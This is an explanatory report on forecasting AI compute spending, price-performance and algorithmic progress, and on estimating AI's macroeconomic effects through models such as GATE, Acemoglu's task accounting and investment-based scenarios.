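The time from planning a model to deploying it also grows with the size of the investment. In 2025, Epoch AI argued that this would slow the growth of compute even if investors had enough money. The returns on AI are uncertain, so investors prefer to scale up about tenfold at a time and see what the new models earn before deciding on the next step.

| What the developer needs | Compute investment | Lead time |
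|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Close to zero |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Going from $30 million to $300 billion takes four tenfold increases, and the lead time rises by four to five years. Each tenfold increase therefore adds about a year.

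Epoch AI uses the example of OpenAI, which in 2025 probably had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2x a year. This growth rate comes from OpenAI's compute spending, which rose from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025. At a steady 2.2x a year, $15 billion would grow 67-fold in a little over five years, giving OpenAI a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With longer lead times, Epoch AI puts the date at around 2035.

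That delay is so long because Epoch AI lets delays accumulate. Growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes 1.8 tenfold increases, so the lead time at the end is only 1.8 years longer than at the start, and adding this once to the original date would give 2032. If instead each 2.2-fold step has to wait for the results of the step before, it takes one year plus whatever has been added to the lead time since 2025. The first step then takes about 14 months and the fifth about two and a half years. The whole path takes a little over ten years, which reproduces the 2035 date.

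The table below applies all three methods to the same $15 billion. The ceiling is $1 trillion, a little under 1% of world GDP.

| Method | Mid-2030 | Mid-2035 | Date of $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 2.2x growth | $770 billion | $40 trillion | Late 2030 |
| 2.2x growth up to the ceiling | $770 billion | $1 trillion | Late 2030 |
| Growth slowed by lead times | $190 billion | $950 billion | Late 2035 |

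Under the constant-growth method, OpenAI's compute, measured in dollars, would exceed current annual US GDP by 2035. The other two methods give estimates within about 5% of each other for 2035, but their estimates for 2030 differ by a factor of four.

The delay could be shorter, with good reason. xAI built its Colossus data center in 122 days, compared with the usual one to two years. Developers can apply for permits before they have the money, and investors who trust benchmark results don't need to wait for revenue. Epoch AI accepts that each tenfold increase might add as little as four months. Under the same reconstruction, that brings the date forward to 2032.

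So far, OpenAI has sped up. Its compute budget roughly tripled from 2025 to 2026, while even the undelayed projection had it growing only 2.2-fold. In April 2026, The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* reported that the company had met its 2029 target for US capacity years early. But that total includes contracted capacity, and three of the ten gigawatts had been signed in the previous 90 days. OpenAI's data centers could draw only 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, so most of the construction was still to come and the lead-time argument has not yet been fully tested.

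### Forecasts for 2027 and 2030

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, measured spending on individual supercomputers. They searched the web for announcements from 2019 to early 2025, used a language model to extract names and chip counts, and checked the candidates by hand, which gave them about 500 systems. They fitted trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they first ran, and found that hardware cost grew 1.9x a year, power 2x and computing performance 2.5x.

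The leading system in March 2025 was Colossus, with about $7 billion of hardware. If hardware cost grows 1.9x a year, the leading system in June 2030 would have about $200 billion of hardware, plus perhaps $90 billion for the data center. It would contain two million chips and draw 9 gigawatts, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. Pilz and colleagues expect power to be the main constraint, but think companies may get around it by spreading a training run over several sites.

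This projection's growth rate is more certain than its starting level. The growth rate's 90% confidence interval, 1.8x to 2.1x a year, gives a 2030 cost of roughly $150 billion to $340 billion. But the leading system in the data in June 2024 was a Meta cluster costing $900 million, and 1.9x annual growth from there gives only $42 billion by June 2030. Nine months later the leading system was Colossus, which cost nearly eight times as much. A projection that starts from a record-holder right after a jump carries the whole jump into every later year. Starting from Colossus may still be the better choice, because the dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity and could easily have missed a larger system in 2024.

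Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, commissioned by Google DeepMind, assumes that recent trends continue unless there is an obvious reason for them to stop. Epoch AI examines investment, data, chips and power and finds no clear obstacle before 2030. On current trends, the largest training runs in 2030 would use about 10^29 FLOP, a thousand times the compute of the leading models when the report appeared, on clusters costing about $200 billion. The cost of training a frontier model, with the hardware cost spread over the hardware's useful life, grows 2.5x a year. This is faster than the 1.9x a year for hardware, partly because training runs have been getting longer and so use up more of the hardware's life.

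By stopping at 2030, this forecast mostly avoids the limit set by the world's supply of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that a frontier training run used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI compute while it was under way. Training compute was growing 4–5x a year and installed compute only 2.3x. If runs stay the same length, a single run would need all the world's AI chips after about five to seven years. A forecast that extended the same trends to 2035 would therefore reach that limit.

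*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) starts with chip production. It accompanies *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes human researchers by the end of 2027. Dean projects that chips will improve 1.35x a year and production will grow 1.65x, so the world's stock of AI compute will grow about 2.25x a year. The main limits on production are advanced packaging, which connects processors to memory, and the supply of high-bandwidth memory. Dean assumes that manufacturers double their raw capacity for both each year but lose a factor of 1.2 to designs that are harder to make.

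In this forecast, the world's stock of AI compute grows from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. The leading AI company's share of that stock grows about 1.5x a year, so its compute grows 3.4x a year. Each dollar buys more computation every year, so the company's compute costs grow more slowly, by roughly 2.4x a year, and reach $100 billion in 2027.

Projecting compute from supply can show future slowdowns that past spending would not reveal. Dean expects wafer production to become a limit after 2027 and to cut growth in chip output from 1.65x to about 1.25x a year. The leading company's share of the world's compute also cannot keep rising indefinitely. It goes from 5% in 2024 to 20% in 2027, and if it then grew 1.5x a year, it would reach 100% by about the end of 2031.

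### What OpenAI and Anthropic have done since

OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has directly disclosed its computing capacity over several years. From those disclosures, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the company had about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 17 times as many two years later. Capacity at the end of 2025 could be anywhere from 1.25 to 2.19 million H100-equivalents, so even if the 2024 estimate is exact, capacity could have grown by 3.2x to 5.7x in 2025.

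Anthropic's compute bill was $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 and $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, according to its IPO filing, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

| Quantity | Source | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware cost of the leading supercomputer, 2019–2025 | Pilz and colleagues | 1.9x |
| OpenAI's compute spending, before any delays | Epoch AI, 2025 | 2.2x |
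| Leading company's compute spending, projected to 2027 | Dean | 2.4x |
| Cost of training a frontier model | Epoch AI, *AI in 2030* | 2.5x |
| OpenAI's compute spending, 2025 to 2026 budget | Epoch AI, 2026 | about 3x |
| Anthropic's compute spending, first half of 2025 to first half of 2026 | Tom's Hardware | 3.8x |
| OpenAI's computing capacity, 2023–2025 | Epoch AI, 2026 | about 4x |

The latest growth is faster than every spending trend the forecasts used. Part of the gap comes from differences in what is measured, since a company can add many machines without making its largest one much bigger. But Dean's forecast covers a company's whole compute bill, and its $40 billion for 2026 is still below OpenAI's $50 billion budget for that year. *AI 2027* as a whole can't be judged until more of its dates have passed.

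Using the new rates in a long projection would be risky. If OpenAI's budget kept tripling from $50 billion, it would reach $4 trillion in 2030, far more than the company plans to spend. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports that a July presentation puts compute and infrastructure spending at about $856 billion for 2026–2030. Starting from $50 billion, steady growth of about 1.65x a year would produce that total, with spending of roughly $370 billion in 2030. So OpenAI is planning for growth to slow sharply, even though it has just raised its planned spending.

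In February, OpenAI had given investors a target of roughly $600 billion through 2030, which implies growth of 1.45x a year and about $220 billion in the final year. The total rose 43% in five months, but the implied 2030 figure rose by two-thirds. A forecaster who takes a starting level from the final year of such a plan is therefore using its least stable part. Stan notes that some of the increase may reflect different definitions, since the February figure covered compute and the July figure was described as including infrastructure too. Business Standard's *OpenAI expects $600 bn in compute spending through 2030 ahead of IPO* (2026) notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had earlier spoken of commitments of $1.4 trillion for 30 gigawatts.

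Revenue growth is the best reason to expect compute spending to keep growing fast for a while longer. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) finds that OpenAI's annualized revenue tripled in a year to over $40 billion and that Anthropic's more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic's revenue per dollar spent on compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026.

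Anthropic has also signed contracts for about $800 billion of further capacity. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once delivered, nearly six times what it was paying in the first half of 2026. For the next few years, signed contracts like these are probably a better guide to spending than any fitted trend, as long as the buyer can pay. Anthropic's annualized revenue in the second quarter was about $46 billion.

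### Three costs that move in different directions

Once the spending path is set, the forecaster needs to know what the money buys. This requires keeping three costs apart:

- the price of a unit of computation, such as dollars per 10^18 FLOP
- the cost of a fixed ability, such as training a model as good as GPT-4.5
- the cost of the most advanced model at any given time

The price of computation falls as chips improve. The cost of reaching a given level of ability falls faster, because developers also need less computation to reach it. The cost of the most advanced model can still rise, because its developers use the savings, and a great deal of new money, to train a better one. The training compute of the largest runs therefore grows faster than computation per dollar, and the cost of each run rises.

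The table below starts every cost at 100. It uses Epoch AI's estimates that price-performance improves 49% a year and the cost of frontier runs grows 3.5x a year. For algorithmic progress, it uses a range from threefold a year to tenfold, which is Ho's guess.

| Cost | Change per year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| A unit of computation | Divided by 1.49 | 30 |
| Training to a fixed ability | Divided by 4.5 to 15 | 0.03 to 1.1 |
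| Training the most advanced model | Multiplied by 3.5 | 4,300 |

At these rates, a developer could match a $400 million model from early 2025 for between $120,000 and $4.5 million by early 2028, while a new frontier training run would cost about $17 billion. CNAS, a Washington think tank, concluded in 2024 that only a few companies may be able to afford to train frontier models, but that the abilities of earlier frontier models are likely to spread quickly.

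Anthropic's accounts show the same pattern in running costs. In September 2026, the company said its Opus 5.5 model cost about 40% less per task than Opus 5. Its total compute bill nearly quadrupled over the year to mid-2026. Forecasters therefore can't assume that total spending will fall when the cost per task does.

### The price of computation depends on the window

Forecasts of how fast computation will get cheaper depend on which years are used to measure the trend. Long-run data have suggested that the price falls tenfold every 4 years, and some recent data suggest every 12. Over 20 years, the first trend would make computation 100,000 times cheaper and the second only 46 times. Lohn and Musser cite a long-run average in which computation per dollar has doubled about every 2.3 years since the 1940s, or grown tenfold in under 8 years. For the decade before 2022, they give a doubling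 time of three to five years, or tenfold growth in 10 to 17 years.

A rate based on only the most recent years can also mislead, because a short window can easily fall between two chip generations or inside a shortage. Lohn and Musser found that the price of a computation had not fallen since 2017. A forecaster who extended that trend into the 2020s would have missed the 49% yearly improvement that Epoch AI has measured since 2023. For a projection of ten years or more, it is safer to run both a long-window and a short-window rate, and to depart from the long-run rate only for a reason that should persist, such as a physical limit.

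Part of the apparent stall after 2017 came from the unit of measurement. Nvidia's A100 chip of 2020 performed only about 5% more standard 32-bit operations per dollar than the V100 of 2017. But neural networks tolerate less precise numbers, and Nvidia used these to make its newest processors train two to three times faster than its 2017 ones. A price series for 32-bit operations leaves out most of that gain, while one that always uses the lowest available precision includes it. But chip designers cannot cut precision indefinitely, because AI performance eventually suffers.

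Purchase prices and rental prices can also move in opposite directions. AI chips have been getting about 30% more cost-effective a year, yet their hourly rental price rose by about 30% in early 2026 as demand exceeded supply. A developer renting the same chips on a fixed budget got 23% less computation. A forecaster who assumed the usual 30% gain would have overestimated that developer's compute by a factor of 1.7.

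### Trends in time and learning curves

So far the price has fallen with the calendar. A learning curve, also known as Wright's law, makes it fall with experience: each doubling of cumulative output, meaning everything manufacturers have ever made, cuts the unit cost by a fixed percentage. In symbols:

cost = starting cost × (cumulative output / starting cumulative output)^(−b)

Here b sets how steep the curve is. The world's AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, which is about 1.6 doublings. If price-performance rises 49% a year while compute grows at that pace, each doubling cuts the cost by 22%, and b is about 0.36.

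The learning curve and the time trend give the same forecast as long as cumulative output keeps tripling every year. Output has mostly grown fast while prices fell, so past data cannot easily show which is right. The forecasts diverge when output growth slows. If cumulative output grows only 25% a year, the learning curve gives price-performance gains of about 8% a year, while the time trend still gives 49%. After ten years, the two forecasts of price-performance differ by a factor of 24.

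A forecaster who believes in the learning curve and lowers projected spending must also lower projected price-performance. Any slowdown in spending then reduces compute through both factors, rather than through spending alone as it would with a time trend.

The truth is probably somewhere between the two. Dean estimates that AI chips used at most about 3% of the capacity of TSMC's two most advanced production processes in 2023. Makers of phones and computers paid for much of the learning behind those processes, and would keep funding some of it if AI spending stalled. Packaging and high-bandwidth memory depend much more on AI demand, so a slump in that demand should slow their progress more. The calculation above also counts output in H100-equivalents, which already include the improvement in chips. Counting physical chips would give fewer doublings of output and therefore a steeper learning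 curve.

### Algorithmic progress differs by task

Researchers estimate algorithmic progress from a benchmark by asking how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement. The estimate depends on the benchmark. According to *AI in 2030*, a tenfold increase in training compute has recently been associated with a gain of about 14 percentage points on GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions, and 19 points on a set of hard mathematics problems. A new training method that raised both scores by 14 points without using more compute would therefore count as a tenfold efficiency gain in science and a 5.5-fold gain in mathematics. If such a gain came every year, the two cumulative estimates would differ by a factor of about six after three years.

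Estimates are impossible for some tasks. If older models score no better than chance, no one can say how much compute they would have needed to succeed, and if every new model gets nearly full marks, the scores can't show further progress.

Whether the estimate covers training or use also matters. Epoch AI finds that developers can often substitute about ten times more computation when answering for ten times more in training, without changing the model's ability. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, made that trade much cheaper. A new model can therefore match an older model's score with far less training but cost more per answer. The training cost matters most for judging who can build a dangerous model, while studying wages requires the cost per task.

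Savings differ even between models from the same company in the same month. When Anthropic announced the 40% saving for Opus 5.5, it gave a figure of 25% for typical workloads on Fable 5.1, another new model. Both figures combine lower prices with better efficiency, so neither measures algorithmic progress alone.

These differences make it hard to defend a single rate of algorithmic progress over a long horizon. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the cost of training a $400 million model falls to $1 million in about 2.6 years, even if chip prices don't change. If they improve threefold a year, it takes about 5.5 years. A forecaster should use a rate measured on tasks close to the ability being forecast and, if no one has measured one, project a date under each of these two rates.

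## Projecting the economic effects

Forecasters estimate AI's effect on economic output in three main ways. They add up cost savings task by task, build a model in which AI raises output and the extra output pays for more compute, or start from what companies are investing and calculate how productive AI must be to justify it. Their estimates of extra annual growth range from about 0.1 to more than 20 percentage points, mostly because their starting assumptions differ.

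### Adding up cost savings

Task-based accounting treats AI as a cheaper way to do work that people already do:

productivity gain = share of work affected × labor saved on that work × labor's share of costs

The best-known estimate of this kind is in economist Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). About 20% of work, weighted by wages, is exposed to AI, and Acemoglu assumes that firms will find AI worth using for 23% of that work within ten years, or 4.6% of all work. Experiments on professional writing and customer support suggest that AI saves an average of 27% of the labor, and labor accounts for about 57% of costs. Multiplying 4.6% by 27% and 57% gives 0.7%.

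Acemoglu's estimate of 0.7% is the gain over a whole decade in total factor productivity, or output per unit of labor and capital combined. GDP should rise by more, because higher productivity makes extra investment worthwhile. If capital grows in line with output, GDP rises by about 1.2%. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, cite the 0.7% productivity gain, while Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, cite a GDP increase of less than 2%. The two figures are consistent, though they look like different forecasts.

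More optimistic economists use the same formula with larger inputs:

| Input | Acemoglu | Higher values |
|---|---|---|
| Work exposed to AI | 20% | 60% |
| Share of this worth automating within ten years | 23% | 50% |
| Labor saved | 27% | 40% |
| Labor's share of costs | 57% | 57% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% |

The 60% is close to the International Monetary Fund's estimate of the share of jobs exposed to AI in rich countries, and the 40% is the time saved in the writing experiment alone. The 50% is a guess. Each input changes by a factor of three at most, but together the changes raise the result almost tenfold. The result then matches the median estimate in *AI and Growth* (2024), where Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put a range of published values into Acemoglu's framework. Their median was 0.68 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, with a range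 of 0.07 to 1.24.

Compute doesn't appear in this formula, so it can affect the result only by changing the share of work that AI can do or how much labor AI saves. Acemoglu's values for these rest on experiments with early chatbots. Someone who expects effective compute to grow even tenfold a year can't reasonably hold those values fixed for a decade. The formula also leaves out new products and scientific discoveries, which would add to the gain.

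Bottlenecks, by contrast, lower growth forecasts. If a product requires every task, making some of them nearly free doesn't raise output much, because the slow ones still limit it. The growth economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti put these "weak links" at the center of their model. According to Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, they find that output would be about 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100.

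### The feedback loop in *GATE*

A task-based estimate gives a one-time gain. In a model with feedback, such as Davidson's or Epoch AI's *GATE*, the gain pays for more compute, which automates more tasks. The default version of *GATE* projects that world output will grow 23% in 2027.

*GATE* assumes by default that compute investment starts at $200 billion a year, within a plausible range of $50 billion to $800 billion. Epoch AI based the default on the roughly $50 billion a quarter that major AI firms spent in 2024. A "social planner", an imaginary decision-maker for the whole world, then chooses how much output to consume each year and how much to invest in chips, research and ordinary capital. The planner tries to maximize the lifetime welfare of an average household.

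Buying compute quickly costs extra. If a year's purchases equal x times the existing stock, the default settings in Epoch AI's documentation multiply their cost by

((1 + 2x)⁴ − 1) / 8x

Adding half the existing stock in a year therefore costs 3.75 times the normal price, and doubling the stock costs ten times the normal price. The world's AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, so buyers added at least twice the existing stock. Under the formula, that would have cost 39 times the normal price, but buyers paid far less. The formula therefore seems to raise costs too steeply for the growth of recent years, although it may be about right for the much larger purchases the planner wants to make.

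Research initially improves chips by 27.5% a year and software by 70%. Extra money speeds up these improvements only slightly. For example, doubling the software research budget raises software's yearly improvement from 70% to about 77%.

The planner divides the resulting effective compute between training AI and running it. Epoch AI assumes that AI can do 10% of tasks at the start and all of them once training compute reaches 10^36.5 effective FLOP, a figure taken from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 comparison of AI with the human brain and evolution. The largest training run at the start of 2025 used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, 10.8 orders of magnitude less. Further automation takes place over the last 55% of that gap, starting at about 4 × 10^30 FLOP. Each tenfold increase in training compute after that adds 15 percentage points to the share of tasks AI can do.

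Developers in *GATE* can also reach that threshold with less training by using more compute when the model answers, which is equivalent to up to 2.5 orders of magnitude more training compute. At that maximum, a training run of about 10^28 FLOP is enough, or around 230 times the largest run of early 2025. If effective training compute grew tenfold a year, developers would reach that scale in less than two and a half years.

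The model then converts compute into the number of workers it can replace. Matching one worker takes 10^15 FLOP a year on the easiest tasks and 10^24 on the hardest, which is more than 30 H100 chips can perform in a year. A task 30% of the way along this logarithmic scale needs about 5 × 10^17. At that rate, the compute available for running AI at the start of the simulation could replace 20 billion workers, more than five times the world's labor force. (Tasks that AI can do only by thinking for longer need more compute than this.) So once AI can do a task of moderate difficulty, the supply of labor for it is practically unlimited.

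At this stage, the remaining human work limits output. *GATE* combines all tasks with a formula in which a single parameter, ρ, sets how well more of one task can make up for less of another. The further ρ is below zero, the more the scarce tasks limit total output, which economists call a Baumol effect. The default is −0.65 and the plausible range is −0.2 to −5. The table below shows what the formula implies if AI supplies unlimited labor for some tasks, ordinary capital stays fixed and no tasks were automated beforehand.

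| ρ | 30% of tasks automated, workers move to other tasks | 30% automated, workers can't move | 60% automated, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 4.0x output | 3.2x | 36x |
| −0.65 (default) | 1.8x | 1.4x | 4.5x |
| −5 | 1.3x | 1.05x | 2.0x |

This explains much of the gap between *GATE* and Acemoglu. With the default ρ, automating 30% of tasks raises output by 80%. Moving the displaced workers to other tasks would alone raise it by 26%, roughly the kind of gain that task-based accounting measures. The rest comes from having far more of the automated work than anyone needed before. It is an open question whether a hundred times as many translations, legal drafts or software tests would be worth much to the economy, and ρ sets *GATE*'s assumption about this.

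### What *GATE* predicted and what happened

In the default run, world growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. Growth above 30%, which economists in this debate call explosive, requires AI that can do 50–70% of tasks. These shares include all the tasks AI is able to do, though firms may take years to use it for them.

The investment path was far too high from the first year. Potlogea and Ho report that the planner's best choice for 2025 was to invest $25 trillion in AI, nearly a quarter of world output. According to Wachter and Wachter, the five largest US spenders invested $381 billion that year in AI and everything else combined. Even several times that amount would be a small fraction of $25 trillion.

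The economy also doesn't look as if it is about to grow by 23%. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that US GDP grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second and the fastest in a year.

This is less damaging to *GATE* than to an ordinary forecast. Epoch AI describes the results as conditional on the model's assumptions, warns against reading them as its own predictions, and explains that early investment can differ greatly from today's because the planner optimizes from the start. The assumption that failed most clearly is that the world would invest like a well-informed planner who is certain that full automation will come. The links from compute to automation and from automation to output have hardly been tested yet. A forecaster could still use those parts with a realistic spending path in place of the planner's.

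Correcting the $200 billion starting figure to a 2026 value would probably have little effect, because the planner immediately chooses a different level of investment. Epoch AI lists the parameters that matter most as the compute needed for full automation, the width of the automation range, and the returns to research on chips and software, and does not include starting investment.

### The economists' objections

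The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin, who discussed the model in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, put the chance of such growth in 2027 at about one in a thousand. Benzell's reasoning can be used to check any near-term forecast. He assumes that a quarter of all work can be done remotely, so AI could take it over without new robots or factories. If AI did all of it for free, the task-based formula would give a gain of about 14%, well short of 23%. The rest would have to come from physical work, and there isn't time to build the machines for it.

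Benzell and Fradkin also found that the model's settings hardly allow for slow growth. With the most pessimistic values that the online version accepts, Benzell still got 10% world growth in 2030. Fradkin narrowed the automation range from 55% of the gap to 40%, which raises the compute needed to start the climb about 40-fold, but this delayed the boom by only one year. The planner's enormous spending makes effective compute grow so fast that even a large error in the threshold changes the timing little. With spending at its actual level, the same error would shift the timing more.

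Benzell and Fradkin think a single ρ for the whole economy is hard to defend, because it assumes that trimming a hedge and driving a bus substitute for each other exactly as well as any other two tasks. Most pairs of tasks may substitute well enough, but bottlenecks come from the few that don't, so Benzell advises users to choose a ρ further below zero than would fit the average pair. Benzell also wanted users to be able to set the saving rate, because governments can change it by running deficits and because automation would shift income from workers to owners of capital, who may save differently.

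In a review published by Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub was more favorable and recommended that *GATE* appear in a journal. Golub praised its separate treatment of software and hardware progress but doubted that ρ would stay constant, since an AI that assists experts today may later replace or supervise them. Golub also pointed out that people may find new tasks as AI takes over old ones, and that developers ignore the risks of their research and its benefits to others.

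Potlogea and Ho, who both worked on *GATE*, agree that 23% growth in 2027 is "extremely unlikely". They answer several of the other objections with optional settings. One makes developers invest less because rivals share the benefits of research, another makes investors unsure whether full automation is possible, and a third stops displaced workers from changing tasks. With all three switched on, growth is still 12% when AI can do 40% of tasks, and it becomes explosive near full automation. The first two settings lower the planner's initial investment only from 24% of world output to around 15%, so they don't explain why actual investment is so low. Potlogea and Ho say they don't know the main reason.

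The modelers resist adding further brakes just to make the output look reasonable, because at some point they would be choosing the answer. That concern is fair, but it also applies to the default settings. A wrong investment forecast is evidence about the model, and anyone using the model to forecast the 2030s should want to know which part caused the error.

Some critics think *GATE* is too cautious. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher, found that its 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than his median expectation. He thinks the model effectively ignores AI that is faster or better than people, which could speed up research and even the building of chip factories. Potlogea and Ho take the criticism from both sides as a reason for moderate confidence in either direction, but both criticisms could be right, since *GATE*'s forecast could be far too fast for 2027 and too slow for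 the years after AI passes human ability.

### Working backwards from investment

Wachter and Wachter assume that companies invest only as much as they expect to earn back, and calculate how productive AI must become to justify the spending. This way, they don't have to guess which tasks AI will automate.

They start from the $155 billion of capital expenditure by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle in 2022, before the boom. If a quarter of AI capital wears out each year and the companies were just replacing it, they owned $620 billion of it. Their spending over 2024–2027 comes to $2,452 billion, including an estimate of $1,090 billion for 2027. For that to be worthwhile, productivity in the AI sector must have risen by a factor of

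(2,452/620 + 0.75) / 1.75 = 2.7

The 0.75 is the share of the original stock left after the first year, and the 1.75 is the new stock plus three years of replacing what wears out. The AI sector produced about 3% of output before the boom, so growing to 2.7 times that size adds about 5% to GDP.

The scenarios then depend on whether AI productivity jumps by the same factor again in 2029 and in 2030. Each jump has a 50% chance.

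| Scenario | Further jumps | Probability | GDP added by 2030 | Average per year | AI's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5% | 0.8 points | 8% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 20% | 2.8 points | 19% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58% | 8.3 points | 39% |

The probabilities are assumptions. Wachter and Wachter chose 50% because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty about a yes-or-no event, and they cite the wide spread of expert opinion in support. In one survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the combined forecast was a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. But surveys like this cover what AI will be able to do, not how much output will rise, so they offer little support for a jump of any particular size. The average of the three scenarios is a gain of 26%, and more than half of that comes from the singularity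 case.

The starting figure affects some scenarios much more than others. Like company guidance, the $155 billion includes non-AI spending. Suppose that only half of the 2022 spending was for AI and that the other half continued unchanged. The AI sector then starts at half the size, but its productivity must have risen 4.4-fold. These two changes cancel in the moderate case, which stays at about 5%. But the transformative case rises from about 20% to 28%, and the singularity case from 58% to almost 130%, because each further jump is now also 4.4-fold. The singularity result therefore depends heavily on how much of their 2022 spending five companies devoted to AI.

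Wachter and Wachter use the stock market to estimate the chance of another jump after 2030. Dividends on the S&P 500 are about 1% of share prices, so if investors require a real return of 8%, they must expect dividends to grow about 7% a year. A 4% yearly chance of another jump would produce that expected growth. The required return includes an assumed 5-point premium for the risk of holding shares, and lowering the premium to 3 points would reduce the estimated chance to less than 3% a year. With a 4% chance, the moderate scenario adds an average of 30% to GDP by 2050, and 80% of the simulated paths fall between 5% and 58%.

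All of this measures what companies believe. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the investment could be a bubble, or a race in which each company builds for customers that only one of them can win. The calculation also relies on total spending, but a company that fears being left behind may spend as much as one that expects large profits from AI. Comparing the spending with the companies' revenue can help distinguish these cases.

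### Growth without AI

An economic effect of AI is the difference between the path the economy takes with AI and the path it would take without it. Nobody can observe the path without AI, so forecasters have to assume it, just as they assume a starting level or a growth rate.

The assumed rate of ordinary growth matters a great deal over long horizons. An economy growing 2.5% a year is 10% larger after ten years than one growing 1.5%, and 22% larger after twenty. A one-point difference in that rate therefore changes projected output by more than Acemoglu's entire AI effect within two years, and by as much as the transformative scenario after twenty.

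Many published figures leave out the baseline. For example, a forecast that AI will raise GDP by 20% over seven years could mean two things. If GDP ends up 20% higher than it would have been without AI, and it would otherwise have grown 2% a year, total growth is 4.7% a year. If 20% is the total growth, the economy grows only 2.6% a year, and AI adds about 0.6 percentage points. Without the baseline, a reader can't tell which is meant or check the forecast later against actual GDP.

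The models in this section treat the baseline differently. Wachter and Wachter keep all non-AI output at its pre-boom level, so their percentages leave out ordinary growth and a user has to add it. *GATE* has no technological progress outside AI. Without automation, its world economy would eventually grow only as fast as the population, at 0.25% a year. When Epoch AI's introduction to *GATE* describes growth as 2 to 20 times the historical 3%, it compares the model with a baseline that the model can't produce. Epoch AI considers the omission conservative, since other technologies would add to growth. That's reasonable for total growth, but subtracting 3% from a *GATE* result doesn't give the effect of AI.

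Official projections are a convenient baseline, but if a government agency has already raised its growth forecast because of AI, adding a separate AI effect counts the same gain twice. A forecaster should check the agency's productivity assumption and, if it includes AI, remove that part or use an earlier projection.

### Measured effects so far

Even for past years, economists disagree about AI's contribution, partly because they compare the economy with different alternatives.

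Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US GDP growth in the first half of 2025, although it was only 4% of GDP (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*). Furman thought the economy would still have grown without the AI boom. Interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, he said, and growth elsewhere might have made up about half of the difference (Fortune, 2025).

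Imports reduce the figure further. GDP counts only what a country produces, and computer equipment, much of it made in Asia, accounts for roughly three-quarters of the cost of an AI data center. The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* reports that economists at Goldman Sachs, after accounting for imports, concluded that AI investment made "basically zero" difference to US growth in 2025.

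| Estimate | Period | How it treats the alternative | AI's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furman, simple accounting | First half of 2025 | Removes the investment and changes nothing else | 92% of growth |
| Furman, rough adjustment | First half of 2025 | Lets other sectors grow more | About half as much |
| Goldman Sachs | 2025 | Subtracts imported equipment | About zero |
| Wells Fargo | Year to spring 2026 | Subtracts imported equipment | About a quarter of growth |
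| Furman, simulation | Up to late 2026 | Reruns the economy without the boom | GDP 0.3% higher, or 0.6% with the stock market boom |

The Wells Fargo figure comes from Marketplace's *Second quarter GDP growth is brought to you by the letters* (2026).

The simulation in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) is the most complete of these. It used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to compare the actual path with one that had no data-center boom. Building data centers raised GDP by about 0.3%, and the extra spending encouraged by the accompanying rise in share prices brought the total to about 0.6%. The economy was already close to full employment, so part of the extra demand pushed up interest rates and displaced other investment. The latest GDP figures fit this account. Rainey reports that in the third quarter of 2026, investment in computers and related equipment grew at an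 annual rate of 37.4% while housing investment fell by 3.3%. Furman stresses that the results come from a single model and that the gains could reverse if the boom ended.

Furman's 0.3% is not comparable to *GATE*'s 23% or Acemoglu's 1.2%. Furman estimates the effect of companies' spending on data centers and leaves out any productivity gain from using AI, while the models forecast that gain. The effects of spending and use can move in opposite directions. In Wachter and Wachter's moderate scenario, AI adds 5% to output while yearly AI investment falls to $441 billion, well below the 2026 level. The fall in spending would reduce demand while AI was making the economy more productive.

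Evidence on AI use is still limited. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, finds that adoption is growing rapidly but most firms use AI lightly or not at all. The effects on jobs and productivity appear small so far, and the recent rise in productivity growth probably has causes that predate generative AI. Furman sees signs of a gain but calls them debatable.

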